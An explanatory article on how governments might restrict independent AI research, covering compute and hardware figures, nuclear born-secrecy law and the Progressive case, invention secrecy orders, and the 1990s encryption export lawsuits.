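# Restricting Independent AI Research

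## What independent AI research is and where a government could restrict it

Independent AI research is research on artificial intelligence (AI) done outside the large AI companies and government programmes. University groups, non-profits, volunteer collectives, small firms and individuals invent training methods, test models that other people built, and sometimes build small models of their own. Governments have restricted research in nuclear physics, encryption and virology, and some people who fear that humans will lose control of advanced AI now want limits on AI research too. Industrial AI is easier to restrict than independent research, because it relies on data centres with fixed locations and large electricity supplies, while an independent researcher may need only a few chips.

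### The groups and where the line blurs

Published papers give a rough count of who does AI research. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers about 6,500 conference papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and image generators. Of these, 4,851 had senior authors at universities, 1,425 had senior authors at companies, and 239 came from everyone else, from hospitals to independent researchers. The last number is probably too low as a measure of activity, since hobbyists tend to post code and blog entries and skip conferences. But *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that companies made nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, and the research institute Epoch AI found none from academia.

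Each kind of group has well-known members:

- Among universities, a computer science group at Brown University worked out how long well-known models would take to train on the chips that academics have, which Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, describe.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California is a non-profit. Its researcher Peter Barnett estimated how much computing went into inventing the methods behind current models (Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*).
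- EleutherAI began in 2020 as a collective of volunteers on a chat server and went on to build Pythia, a family of language models that academics use as a test-bed. It has since set up a non-profit of its own.
- Prime Intellect, a small firm, trained a language model called INTELLECT-1 in 2024 on machines in several countries.
- In 2023 a hobbyist known only as kaiokendev posted a way to make Meta's Llama models handle longer texts, at about the time that researchers at Meta arrived at the same method.

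University affiliation alone does not determine whether a researcher is independent. According to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation (NSF), some university researchers use the internal clusters of Google, Meta and NVIDIA through joint projects and student internships, and they cannot always publish or share the results. A doctoral student in that position works for a university but relies on a company's hardware. Public funding also makes the distinction between academic and industrial research less clear by giving universities large computing resources of their own. In 2024, Swiss universities were soon going to share 10,000 top-end chips, according to the Brown group, which checked the number after a Swiss academic gave it a lower one.

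In their census, Hao and colleagues assigned each paper to the first institution its senior author listed. This method works for counting papers but would work badly in a statute, because a professor with a second post at a company could change a project's classification by reordering two affiliations. Lawmakers would have to choose another test, such as who owns the hardware or what the work is about, and each would cover different people.

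### What training a model involves

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. To train a language model, developers have it predict the next word in a passage of text, measure the error, and shift each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. They repeat this over an enormous body of text. They then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose.

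*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) names three technical inputs to AI development: data, algorithms and computing power. Skilled people combine them. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained model weights at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects that a state can count and keep from a buyer, and only a few firms can make the most advanced ones. Sastry and colleagues therefore argue that governments should regulate AI through chips. Independent research is hard to restrict this way because it mainly produces algorithms and findings and needs few chips.

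Two units recur in any discussion of limits. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total number of FLOP in a training run measures how much computing the run took. Speed is a separate quantity, usually given in TFLOP/s, or trillions of operations per second. An H100-equivalent is hardware with the speed of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre AI chip from 2022 that performs about 1,000 TFLOP/s. Eight H100s at full speed for 30 days would therefore perform about

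8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²² FLOP.

Khandelwal and colleagues timed training with ordinary, untuned settings and found that it took about six times as long as the manufacturers' rated speeds implied. The difference between total computation and speed matters in law, because a compute threshold applies to the number of operations in a training run, while a cap on ownership applies to the hardware.

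The next table gives the rated speeds and 2024 prices of the chips most common in universities. The figures are from Khandelwal and colleagues, except the H100's speed, which is from Barnett. The last column is calculated by division.

| Chip | Intended use | Speed (TFLOP/s) | Price per chip | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | Desktop, gaming | 70 | $1,300 | 0.07 |
| A6000 | Workstation | 150 | $4,800 | 0.15 |
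| A100 | Data centre | 310 | $19,000 | 0.31 |
| H100 | Data centre | about 1,000 | about $30,000 | 1 |

A chip's rated speed is only a guide to what it can do. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that a single H100 would train a Pythia model with one billion weights in 34 days, and that eight RTX 3090 gaming cards would take 30 days, even though their combined rated speed is little more than half the H100's. The gaming cards fall behind on larger models because each has 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80. Whoever drafts a cap in H100-equivalents has to decide how to count gaming cards.

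Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less computing. Barnett cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. If that rate held, developers could match a model that takes 1,000 H100s one month to train today by using about 330 for a month next year, and fewer than 40 in three years.

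An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download and run. Much independent research depends on such models. In the papers that Hao and colleagues examined, researchers used Meta's open-weight Llama models more often than any others. A researcher who has the weights can fine-tune a model, adapt it to a new field or study its inner workings. A company's paid interface allows much less of this, because the model stays on the company's machines. Open weights also let researchers skip training, the most expensive step, because someone else has already paid for it.

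### The two scales side by side

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft forecast a combined $720–740 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion and Microsoft about $170 billion (Fitzgerald, 2026; Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). The total is roughly three times what the four companies spent two years earlier, and most of it goes to AI, according to a New York Times count reported in IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. These figures show the scale of what a government would be regulating, but they don't measure research spending, because they also include machines that serve customers and buildings unrelated to AI.

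According to figures from Khandelwal and colleagues, a server with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 in 2024, and the chips alone for an eight-H100 server would cost about $240,000. In the third quarter of 2026 the four companies together spent more than $210 billion, enough to buy the A100 server roughly every eight seconds. The gap in electricity use is similar. The largest AI data centres draw hundreds of megawatts, while an eight-H100 server draws about ten kilowatts.

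Most academics do not have even one such server to themselves. In April 2024 Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions and found that the typical respondent could use four GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing) for days at a time, with a common range of one to eight. Only 10% had access to H100s, and 85% had no budget to rent cloud computing power. One professor at an American liberal arts college had four RTX 3090s in a desktop computer and no cluster.

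The survey is now more than two years old and covered only fifty people, recruited through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, but larger studies are consistent with it. Hao and colleagues found a median of four GPUs among the accepted papers they studied. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Among the 2025 papers that described their hardware, the median was 1,248 TFLOP/s, the speed of four A100s or about one and a quarter H100s. Of the 2025 papers that stated a number of GPUs, only 11.7% used nine or more.

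Both counts include papers from companies, which would push the figures up, but some authors report only part of what they used, which would push the figures down. When Hao and colleagues asked first authors about 140 papers, 46% said they had used more GPUs than the paper stated.

Universities also run clusters shared by many projects, so a hardware limit that exempted a single research group could still cover the cluster that group depends on. The NSF workshop report puts a typical shared campus system at a few hundred data-centre GPUs. Australian institutions averaged 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users, or about one for every three users, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025). *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) describes the US university sector as "considerably less resourced" than national laboratories and industry.

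### Why some want restrictions and others oppose them

People who want independent research restricted mostly point to algorithmic progress. If the computing needed for a dangerous capability keeps falling, a limit on large data centres becomes less effective each year, and Barnett warns that states may become unable to monitor all the computing that matters. Independent researchers help reduce the computing needed, and they usually publish what they find, so every company and state can use it. They may not need much hardware either. Barnett estimates that about half of the 36 methods he catalogued would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s. Sastry and colleagues also worry that narrow models, built for one purpose such as a military one, could be dangerous without needing a large cluster. Someone who believes that a sufficiently capable AI could kill everyone would accept the loss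 of some research projects to reduce that risk.

Sastry and colleagues nevertheless recommend leaving small-scale computing out of regulation. They warn that controlling AI through chips could threaten personal privacy and concentrate power. Both risks grow as the controls extend to individuals. Allen and Taufer are not writing about restriction, but they argue that computing research needs institutions of many kinds and sizes. They fear that if only the best-resourced institutions can take part, money will shape the field more than the quality of ideas does.

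Outside researchers also check what companies claim. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research tested commercial face-analysis products from three companies. The products misjudged the sex of up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Khandelwal and colleagues give a more technical example. When OpenAI released CLIP, a model that links images to text, in 2021, researchers credited its gains to one feature of the training method. Controlled experiments later showed that they had given that feature too much credit. Khandelwal and colleagues think academic groups are the natural place for such work, but this correction came from researchers at Google, which suggests that rival companies also do some of the checking, at least when they have a reason to.

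From 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers in Chen and colleagues' sample that used the most powerful hardware accounted for 84–90% of the computing capability but only 27–32% of the citations. Much influential work is therefore done on less powerful hardware, which is a reason to protect that work or, for those who want AI to advance more slowly, to restrict it.

The disagreement is largely about whether a rule could stop research that makes dangerous systems cheaper to build without restricting independent checking. The Brown group's project shows how hard that would be. It aimed to let academics run controlled experiments, but the software settings it produced, combined with newer chips, also cut the GPU time for training one model to roughly a third.

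### Five points of intervention

A government that wanted to restrict AI research could act at any of five points:

1. It can withhold funding, and researchers feel a reduction even when nobody means to restrict them: the NSF made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Allen and Taufer, while its total funding held steady.
2. It can limit who may buy or own hardware, as the United States does when it controls the export of advanced AI chips to China.
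3. It can license or forbid the research activity itself, whoever pays for it and whatever it runs on, as a draft treaty proposes for some kinds of AI research.
4. It can let the work go ahead and block publication of the results, as American law does for the design of nuclear weapons.
5. It can control exchange across borders by requiring a licence before anyone sends software or technical knowledge abroad, as the United States did with encryption programs in the 1990s.

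These measures affect some researchers more than others. Funding gives a government the most influence in universities. Hao and colleagues found that government money supported about 85% of the papers that listed their funders, though only 15% of papers listed them. A state that supplies computing power can also influence how it is used. In September 2026, the NSF awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent national AI computing resource for researchers. Neither kind of support gives a government influence over a hobbyist with two gaming graphics cards.

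Hardware controls work best against companies that order chips by the thousand. To restrict hobbyists, a government would have to regulate what people do on their own computers or what they may tell others about it, which would raise legal problems over privacy and free speech.

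## Nuclear secrecy and proposals to classify AI research

The longest-running attempt to control what researchers may share concerns nuclear weapons. In the United States, information about how to design an atomic bomb is secret by law, even when someone outside government works it out independently. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers whether Congress could apply a similar rule to AI research. Its answer depends on how far the US Constitution lets the government stop publication. The history of nuclear secrecy also gives some evidence on whether secrecy keeps a technology from spreading.

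### From voluntary silence to born secrecy

Physicists started nuclear secrecy themselves. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in the United States, feared that Nazi Germany would use published findings to build a bomb, so in 1939 he asked colleagues abroad to withhold their results on chain reactions. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. Szilard had more success after the war began. In February 1940 he withheld a paper of his own, and other physicists withheld several important results, according to a history of classification by Arvin Quist that Mark and Scher quote.

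Quist thinks the most important of these papers was probably one on how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. It showed that graphite, a form of carbon, would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor to sustain the chain reaction. American scientists built their reactors with graphite. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Withholding the American result may therefore have held back the German project. But only a few laboratories could have made the measurement, and the physicists who kept it secret feared the same enemy. AI research is harder to keep secret because it involves thousands of researchers in many countries, who disagree about whether it poses a danger.

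After the war Congress replaced voluntary silence with law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved nuclear weapons development from the army to a civilian commission and created a category of information called Restricted Data. Since Congress rewrote the Act in 1954, the category has covered all data on three subjects:

- the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons";
- the production of special nuclear material, which means plutonium and enriched uranium;
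- the use of that material to produce energy.

Anything that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to review or mark it first. The definition covers the work of a university physicist or an amateur as well as that of a weapons laboratory. Passing on Restricted Data is a crime if the person has reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. The government can also ask a court to forbid publication in advance.

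The 1954 Act also loosened some controls. It let companies use nuclear information to develop civilian power and directed officials to declassify data whose release would not pose an "undue risk". But a physicist outside government still has to wait for an official's decision before publishing his own idea about weapon design.

### When a court may stop publication

A government order that stops speech before publication is a prior restraint. American courts treat it as more serious than a penalty imposed afterwards, because the public never hears the speech and cannot judge whether the government was right to fear it.

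The Supreme Court set out the principle against prior restraint in *Near v. Minnesota* in 1931, when it struck down a state law that officials had used to shut down a scandal-mongering newspaper. The justices allowed for a few exceptions, such as a government at war stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troop ships or the number and location of troops. They also noted that a publisher may still face consequences after publication, such as a defamation suit.

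Forty years later the government tried to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three. In a short unsigned opinion, the Court repeated that there is a "heavy presumption" against any prior restraint and found that the government had not overcome it. The opinion gave no detailed test, and every justice wrote separately.

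Lawyers usually quote the test proposed by Justice Potter Stewart, who would have allowed an injunction only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Only Justice Byron White joined Stewart's opinion, although Mark and Scher cite these words as the Court's own standard. Other justices in the majority wanted stricter rules. William Brennan would have required proof that publication would inevitably and immediately cause something comparable to the loss of a troop ship at sea. Hugo Black, joined by William Douglas, called "security" too vague a word to override the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press. A future court could therefore choose a test that would let the government stop hardly any scientific papers.

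### The hydrogen bomb article

The only court to rule directly on born secrecy did so in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer on energy and nuclear weapons, had written "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" for The Progressive, a political magazine in Wisconsin. The article ran to 3,350 words, according to Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"*, and explained how a hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to set off a separate fusion stage. Morland had no security clearance. He had read encyclopaedias and other published work, toured weapons plants, and interviewed scientists and officials. He wanted to show that official secrecy protected nobody and kept citizens out of a debate about nuclear weapons.

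On 27 February the magazine's managing editor sent a copy to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. The department replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

*United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), the federal judge's opinion in the case, describes sharply conflicting evidence. Morland and his editors argued that any diligent reader could find the same facts. The government replied that the danger lay in bringing the facts together, and that some of the ideas had never appeared in print. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the first atomic bombs, swore that he knew of no public account of the design in the article. Judge Robert Warren agreed that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that he could not find in the public record.

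Warren worried that the article could help a medium-sized country already trying to build a hydrogen bomb avoid approaches that would not work and finish sooner. Only five countries had the bomb some 26 years after the first American explosion, so he thought it was worth protecting the delay before others built one. He did not think the article would let a reader make a weapon. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, and a country would need large industries and skilled scientists to do it.

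Warren based his decision on what he called a disparity of risk. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that mistake, whereas no court could undo a nuclear war that publication might help bring about. He compared the technical passages to wartime troop movements, the exception in *Near*, and concluded that the government had also met Stewart's test. He called the statute the most vital difference from the Pentagon Papers case, since Congress had specifically forbidden anyone to disclose this kind of information.

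He was still uneasy about the result. As far as he knew, no American court had restrained a publication in this way. He offered both sides ten days of mediation by a panel of weapons scientists and journalists, as the Federation of American Scientists had urged. When that failed, he issued a preliminary injunction that barred the magazine from publishing the Restricted Data until a full trial.

The secret lasted about six months. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then described the design in a letter to another senator. One newspaper published that letter, and several others threatened to follow. With the information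 in print, the government dropped its case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) on 1 October, and the magazine ran the article in November.

No higher court decided whether Warren was right. His decision does not bind other judges, and Congress has left the born-secret provisions in place.

### What outsiders can work out for themselves

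Warren recognised that a clever outsider can sometimes deduce what officials are trying to hide. He mentioned the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from photographs in Life magazine. By then, the American government had tested how far outsiders could get in designing a complete weapon.

In 1964 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a country with a few capable physicists and no access to secrets could design a bomb. The laboratory hired physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons. David Dobson and David Pipkorn started the project, and Robert Selden later replaced Pipkorn. The physicists used only unclassified literature. When they wanted to test a component, they described the experiment in writing, and the laboratory's specialists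 told them what the result would have been.

They considered a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another, but decided it was too easy to prove much. They chose implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory considered credible.

The experiment gave the newcomers advantages that a real group might lack, including a salary, time, and answers to questions that would otherwise have required dangerous tests. They designed a fission bomb, which is easier to design than a hydrogen bomb. Still, newcomers working two at a time needed less than three years to reproduce on paper what the government had kept secret since the war. They did not have to make plutonium, machine it or pay for a plant to produce it.

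Mark and Scher point out that only nine states have nuclear weapons and that there are no widely reported cases of a non-state group acquiring one. They suggest that nuclear secrecy deserves some credit, though perhaps indirectly. The Livermore result makes it hard to give secrecy most of the credit, because if two physicists could design a bomb from library books, the main obstacle for everyone else was probably getting the fissile material. Secrecy may have done more to slow the spread of the hydrogen bomb, whose secret ideas were harder to guess, though a determined journalist still found them.

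### Secrecy orders on private inventions

The government far more often imposes scientific secrecy through the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Under the Act, the Patent Office screens new applications and sends sensitive ones to a defence or security agency. If the agency finds that disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office withholds the patent and orders the inventor and anyone else who knows of the invention to keep it secret. An inventor who wilfully disobeys can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years.

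At the end of the 2024 fiscal year, 6,471 of these orders were in force, according to Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The government imposed 356 new orders that year, nearly three times as many as in 2023, and withdrew 40. Most cover inventions by the government or its contractors. There were 21 orders on private inventors in 2020, 29 in 2021, one in 2022, 25 in 2023 and none in 2024.

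These orders stop private speech before publication, so they look like prior restraints. In *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, Nestor (2026) argues that some may be unconstitutional. She asks how the government can silence a private inventor about an idea it never owned when it could not stop newspapers from printing its own classified papers. She also accepts that some inventions are dangerous enough to justify a prior restraint, so the Act as a whole may survive even if a particular order does not.

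Inventors have struggled to get a judge to decide whether secrecy orders violate the First Amendment. Nestor found only two relevant cases that raised the issue. In one, the inventors of a defence against heat-seeking missiles sued the Air Force after the government had lifted the order, and the court held that it could not hear their free-speech claim because the restriction was over. If an inventor sues while an order is in force, the government may invoke state secrets. The Federation of American Scientists called orders on private inventors a "constitutional anomaly" when it reported the figures for 2007, and noted that nobody had ever successfully challenged one.

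An AI researcher could face similar difficulties under a classification law. But the patent system would catch few independent AI researchers, because it screens only people who apply for patents, not volunteers who post training methods online. Even an inventor who wants a patent can usually publish first and apply within a year, and a secrecy order would then protect little because the invention would already be public.

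The categories are also a problem. The current list of sensitive subjects is secret, but Nestor describes the 1971 version, which included solar cells, inflatable boats and any weapons system whose components would bring about "a unique result". An inventor could hardly have known that a boat might be covered. Officials listing dangerous AI methods would have to describe them clearly enough for researchers to recognise their own work, without revealing which methods are worth stealing.

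### The legal case for classifying AI research

Alex Mark, a fellow of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want governments to be able to restrict dangerous AI. They look for the legal obstacles in advance so that lawmakers can plan for them. They discuss a scheme that would let agencies classify AI research wherever it took place. Publishing classified research would carry penalties like those for leaking other secrets.

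They argue as follows:

1. The First Amendment protects academic freedom, so it protects AI research at a university. It probably protects commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly.
2. If the government enforces a classification rule by stopping someone from publishing such research, it imposes what lawyers call a classic prior restraint. Labelling a finding secret is not enough. In the Pentagon Papers case the documents were already classified, and the restraint began only when the government asked the courts to block publication.
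3. Courts presume that such a restraint is unconstitutional. A general appeal to national security will not save it, and the government must show direct, immediate and irreparable harm.
4. *The Progressive* is a rare case in which the government succeeded, and it offers limited help. It concerned a weapon whose destructive power everyone accepted. Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even a risk to human survival.
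5. A classification law would therefore need to set out why a court should accept the danger, and the government would need hard evidence. When they wrote in September 2025, they thought no such demonstration of AI's destructive power existed.

A president could not set up the scheme without Congress. The Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022 that agencies need clear authority from Congress before they decide questions of great economic or political importance. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* in 2024, judges have also stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Mark and Scher conclude that no agency now has the power to classify privately produced AI research. They considered the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used for an executive order on AI in 2023, but it offers poor support for a ban on publishing because its purpose is to secure supplies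 for national defence.

Congress would also have to exempt the new agency from ordinary procedure. Reviews by the White House budget office can take up to 90 days each, and public comment on a complex rule can take 180. Collecting information from researchers would require a separate approval that could take more than 200 days. By the time a rule on a particular method took effect, researchers might have moved on to another. Military and emergency exceptions could shorten the process, but they would give researchers less opportunity to object before a rule took effect.

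Mark and Scher think the government could license AI models more easily than it could classify research. Licensing is an administrative prior restraint, which courts may allow if the standards are clear, decisions are quick, applicants can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal. It remains unsettled whether model code or weights count as speech. The difference between licensing and classification makes industry easier to control than independent research, because companies release the most capable models, while independent researchers mainly produce papers and methods.

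The paper is a limited guide to what judges would do. The institute also lists the project as Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, and describes it there as mentored work outside its team's expertise and a starting point for others.

### Whether an algorithmic finding could meet the test

Suppose an independent researcher finds a way to train a language model with 10% less computing power and wants to post it online. The harm from posting it would be indirect. Someone else would have to adopt the method, combine it with many others, and train a model that turned out to be dangerous. That person or a later user would then have to misuse the model or lose control of it. These steps could take months or years, so the harm would not be immediate either. Publication would be irreversible, because the researcher could not take the method back once others had copied it. But the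 test concerns the damage that follows as well as the loss of the secret.

At the threefold yearly rate of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites, a method that saves 10% is worth

ln(1 / 0.9) ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.1 years,

or about five weeks of ordinary progress. A method that halves the computing is worth about seven and a half months. Secrecy would gain this time only if nobody else found the method, and others may find it just as soon, as Meta's researchers did with kaiokendev's. A court that was asked to silence a researcher for the sake of a few weeks would be unlikely to agree.

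Warren's version of the test was easier for the government to meet. He found "direct, immediate and irreparable" damage because the article would speed up other countries' weapons programmes, although those countries would still have needed years of work. A judge who followed him might accept that an algorithm speeds up the creation of a dangerous AI. The government would then have to prove that the resulting AI would be as destructive as it claimed. In 1979 it had sworn statements from two cabinet secretaries and from Bethe about a weapon that several countries had tested, whereas experts on AI disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely.

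The case would be stronger for some findings, such as a method for turning a freely available model into a tool for designing a pathogen, using hardware that many people own. Few steps would separate publication from harm, and a judge could examine evidence about the pathogen. In discussing licensing, Mark and Scher expect some courts to find the loss of control over AI too abstract, while biological weapons would be closer to dangers that judges already accept.

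Legal opinion on such restraints is divided. Robert Bork, later a federal judge, argued in 1971 that the First Amendment protects only political speech, not scientific expression, a view that would give the government wide power over research papers. Warren's disparity of risk also favours restriction, and people who fear human extinction from AI could use the same argument today. By that reasoning, however, almost any claim of a large enough disaster would justify censorship, however weak the evidence. In a 2005 law review article, Morland objected to the born-secret rule itself. He argued that because the rule covers the use of nuclear weapons as well as their manufacture, it removes from free debate the one policy that has ever put the nation's survival at risk. A broad AI rule could have the same effect if it covered research on how dangerous AI systems are.

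Congress could try to avoid the prior-restraint test by punishing researchers after they publish. Mark and Scher explain that the government seldom prosecutes leakers because a public trial can reveal more secrets, so agencies often prefer to discipline them. Discipline works on an employee with a job and a security clearance to lose. An independent researcher may have neither, which would leave the government with a criminal trial or an injunction.

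### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails

A person who learns how to design a bomb still has to obtain plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Making either takes large plants that other governments can watch, and states closely track existing stocks. Governments therefore never had to rely on secrecy alone to keep people from building nuclear weapons. When the hydrogen bomb design appeared in print in 1979, no reader could have built one without the resources of a state.

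Mark and Scher liken AI chips to fissile material and algorithms to nuclear science, but they recognise that the physical barriers to AI are much lower. Chips are sold openly, and a gaming card can also be used to test a training method. The most capable models still need large data centres, so the comparison with fissile material fits industrial AI better than independent research.

Cheap hardware would strengthen the government's legal case for restricting publication but make the restrictions harder to enforce. If thousands of people could use a dangerous method as soon as they read about it, the harm from publication would be more direct than anything Warren had to consider. But those people could also discover the method themselves, test it at home and pass it on. Mark and Scher warn that monitoring compliance would be extremely difficult, and note that the government struggles to keep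 even its own secrets. In 2023 Jack Teixeira, an American guardsman, leaked Top Secret documents in an online chat group.

AI research is also harder to define than atomic weapons design. Weapons design has few uses beyond building or understanding atomic weapons, so a short definition covers most of what Congress wanted to restrict. A more efficient way to train neural networks might improve a medical scanner, a translation program and a dangerous model. Mark and Scher observe that many of the techniques in advanced AI systems are taught in graduate courses. A definition of AI Restricted Data broad enough to cover the next important method would probably cover much of that teaching too.

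## Export licences for encryption code and whether AI models are speech

Encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the intended recipient can read it, is closer to AI research than bomb design is, because banks and other businesses were using it by the 1970s and anyone with an ordinary computer could test a new method. For more than twenty years, the American government tried to slow its spread by requiring export licences. Three people affected went to court, and their cases are the starting point for arguments about whether an AI model is speech.

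### From a warning letter to a criminal investigation

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), whose conferences and journals carried much of the new academic work on encryption. He warned that authors who shared this work with foreigners might be breaking arms export rules. Meyer worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes, but he wrote as a private member of the IEEE and did not mention his employer. The NSA later denied prompting him. The IEEE held its next encryption meeting as planned, at Cornell University that October. Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor, presented two papers there in place of his students, because a university lawyer thought students would be more exposed if the government prosecuted.

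Justice Department lawyers advised in 1978 that the government could not constitutionally require licences for cryptographic ideas that private scientists had developed. The NSA then tried persuasion. Its director, Bobby Inman, supported a study group of academics, which recommended in 1981 that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication. Authors could refuse any changes the agency requested. One member of the group, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented. He had received a secrecy order on a patent application three years earlier.

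Voluntary review worked only while everyone who had a copy of a paper cooperated. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by one of its researchers, Ralph Merkle, on encryption software. The programmer John Gilmore got a copy and posted it online.

Officials were stricter with programs than with papers. The State Department's list of munitions that nobody could export without a licence included tanks, body armour and software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information". In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a software developer in Colorado, released a free program called PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) that let ordinary people encrypt their email. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the investigation in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published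 PGP's code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could easily read, and the government had not stopped it.

### What Karn, Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish

All three lawsuits concerned source code, the text that a programmer writes in a language such as C. A program called a compiler translates it into object code, the 0s and 1s that a processor runs.

Philip Karn's case tested whether export rules could treat code on a disk differently from the same code in a book. In 1994 he asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with source code printed in its final part. Officials said he could. He then asked about a diskette holding the same code, and they told him it was a munition. The department said it controlled the disk because the software could encrypt messages, regardless of any ideas it might also express.

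In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the government. He held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the decision to call the disk a munition. He could still hear Karn's free-speech claim, but he rejected it under a test from *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 draft-card burning case. The test allows a law aimed at conduct to limit some expression incidentally if the law serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech and limits no more speech than that purpose requires. Karn appealed, but President Clinton moved most encryption licensing to the Commerce Department before the appeal was over. The D.C. Circuit's *Decision in Karn Case* (1997) returned the matter to the trial court to consider Karn's administrative claim under the new arrangements. The order is unpublished, so lawyers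 may not cite it as precedent.

Daniel Bernstein wrote his program, Snuffle, as a doctoral student at Berkeley, partly to make fun of the export rules. The rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the input. Bernstein thought the distinction absurd and wanted to show how easily a hash function could be turned into an encryption system. The code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until somebody supplied one.

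Bernstein wanted to publish a paper, the source code and a set of instructions in English. The State Department at first said that he needed a licence for all three. After he sued, it accepted that the paper did not need one. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the licensing rule was an unlawful prior restraint on speech. In August 1997 she ruled the same way on the Commerce Department's replacement rule.

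Under the Commerce Department rule, anyone who put encryption code on a website was exporting it unless they took precautions to keep foreigners from downloading it. An official decided whether the export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". The department had 90 days to decide or to pass the application to the President, who had no deadline. The department had to settle internal appeals only "within a reasonable time", and no court could review the result. Encryption software was also excluded from the exceptions for published work and fundamental research that were available for other software.

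The government appealed, and in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) a Ninth Circuit panel upheld Patel's ruling by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations, and that text does not lose its protection because a computer can also act on it. She objected mainly to the licensing procedure, which gave officials unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and denied applicants access to a court. A licence with clear criteria and prompt review might have survived. The government had not argued that publication would cause the kind of immediate danger that can justify a prior restraint. Fletcher said the court was not holding that all software is expressive, and in a footnote she gave no opinion on object code.

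Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He saw source code as a part for building an encryption machine, and thought very few people wanted to read it rather than use it. Judge Myron Bright voted with Fletcher but saw merit in Nelson's view, and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

The decision lasted less than five months. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit granted a rehearing before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion, so the opinion has no force as precedent, even in California. The rehearing never happened. According to Brausch's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2016), the government loosened its rules, and the appeals court sent the case back to the lower court in April 2000.

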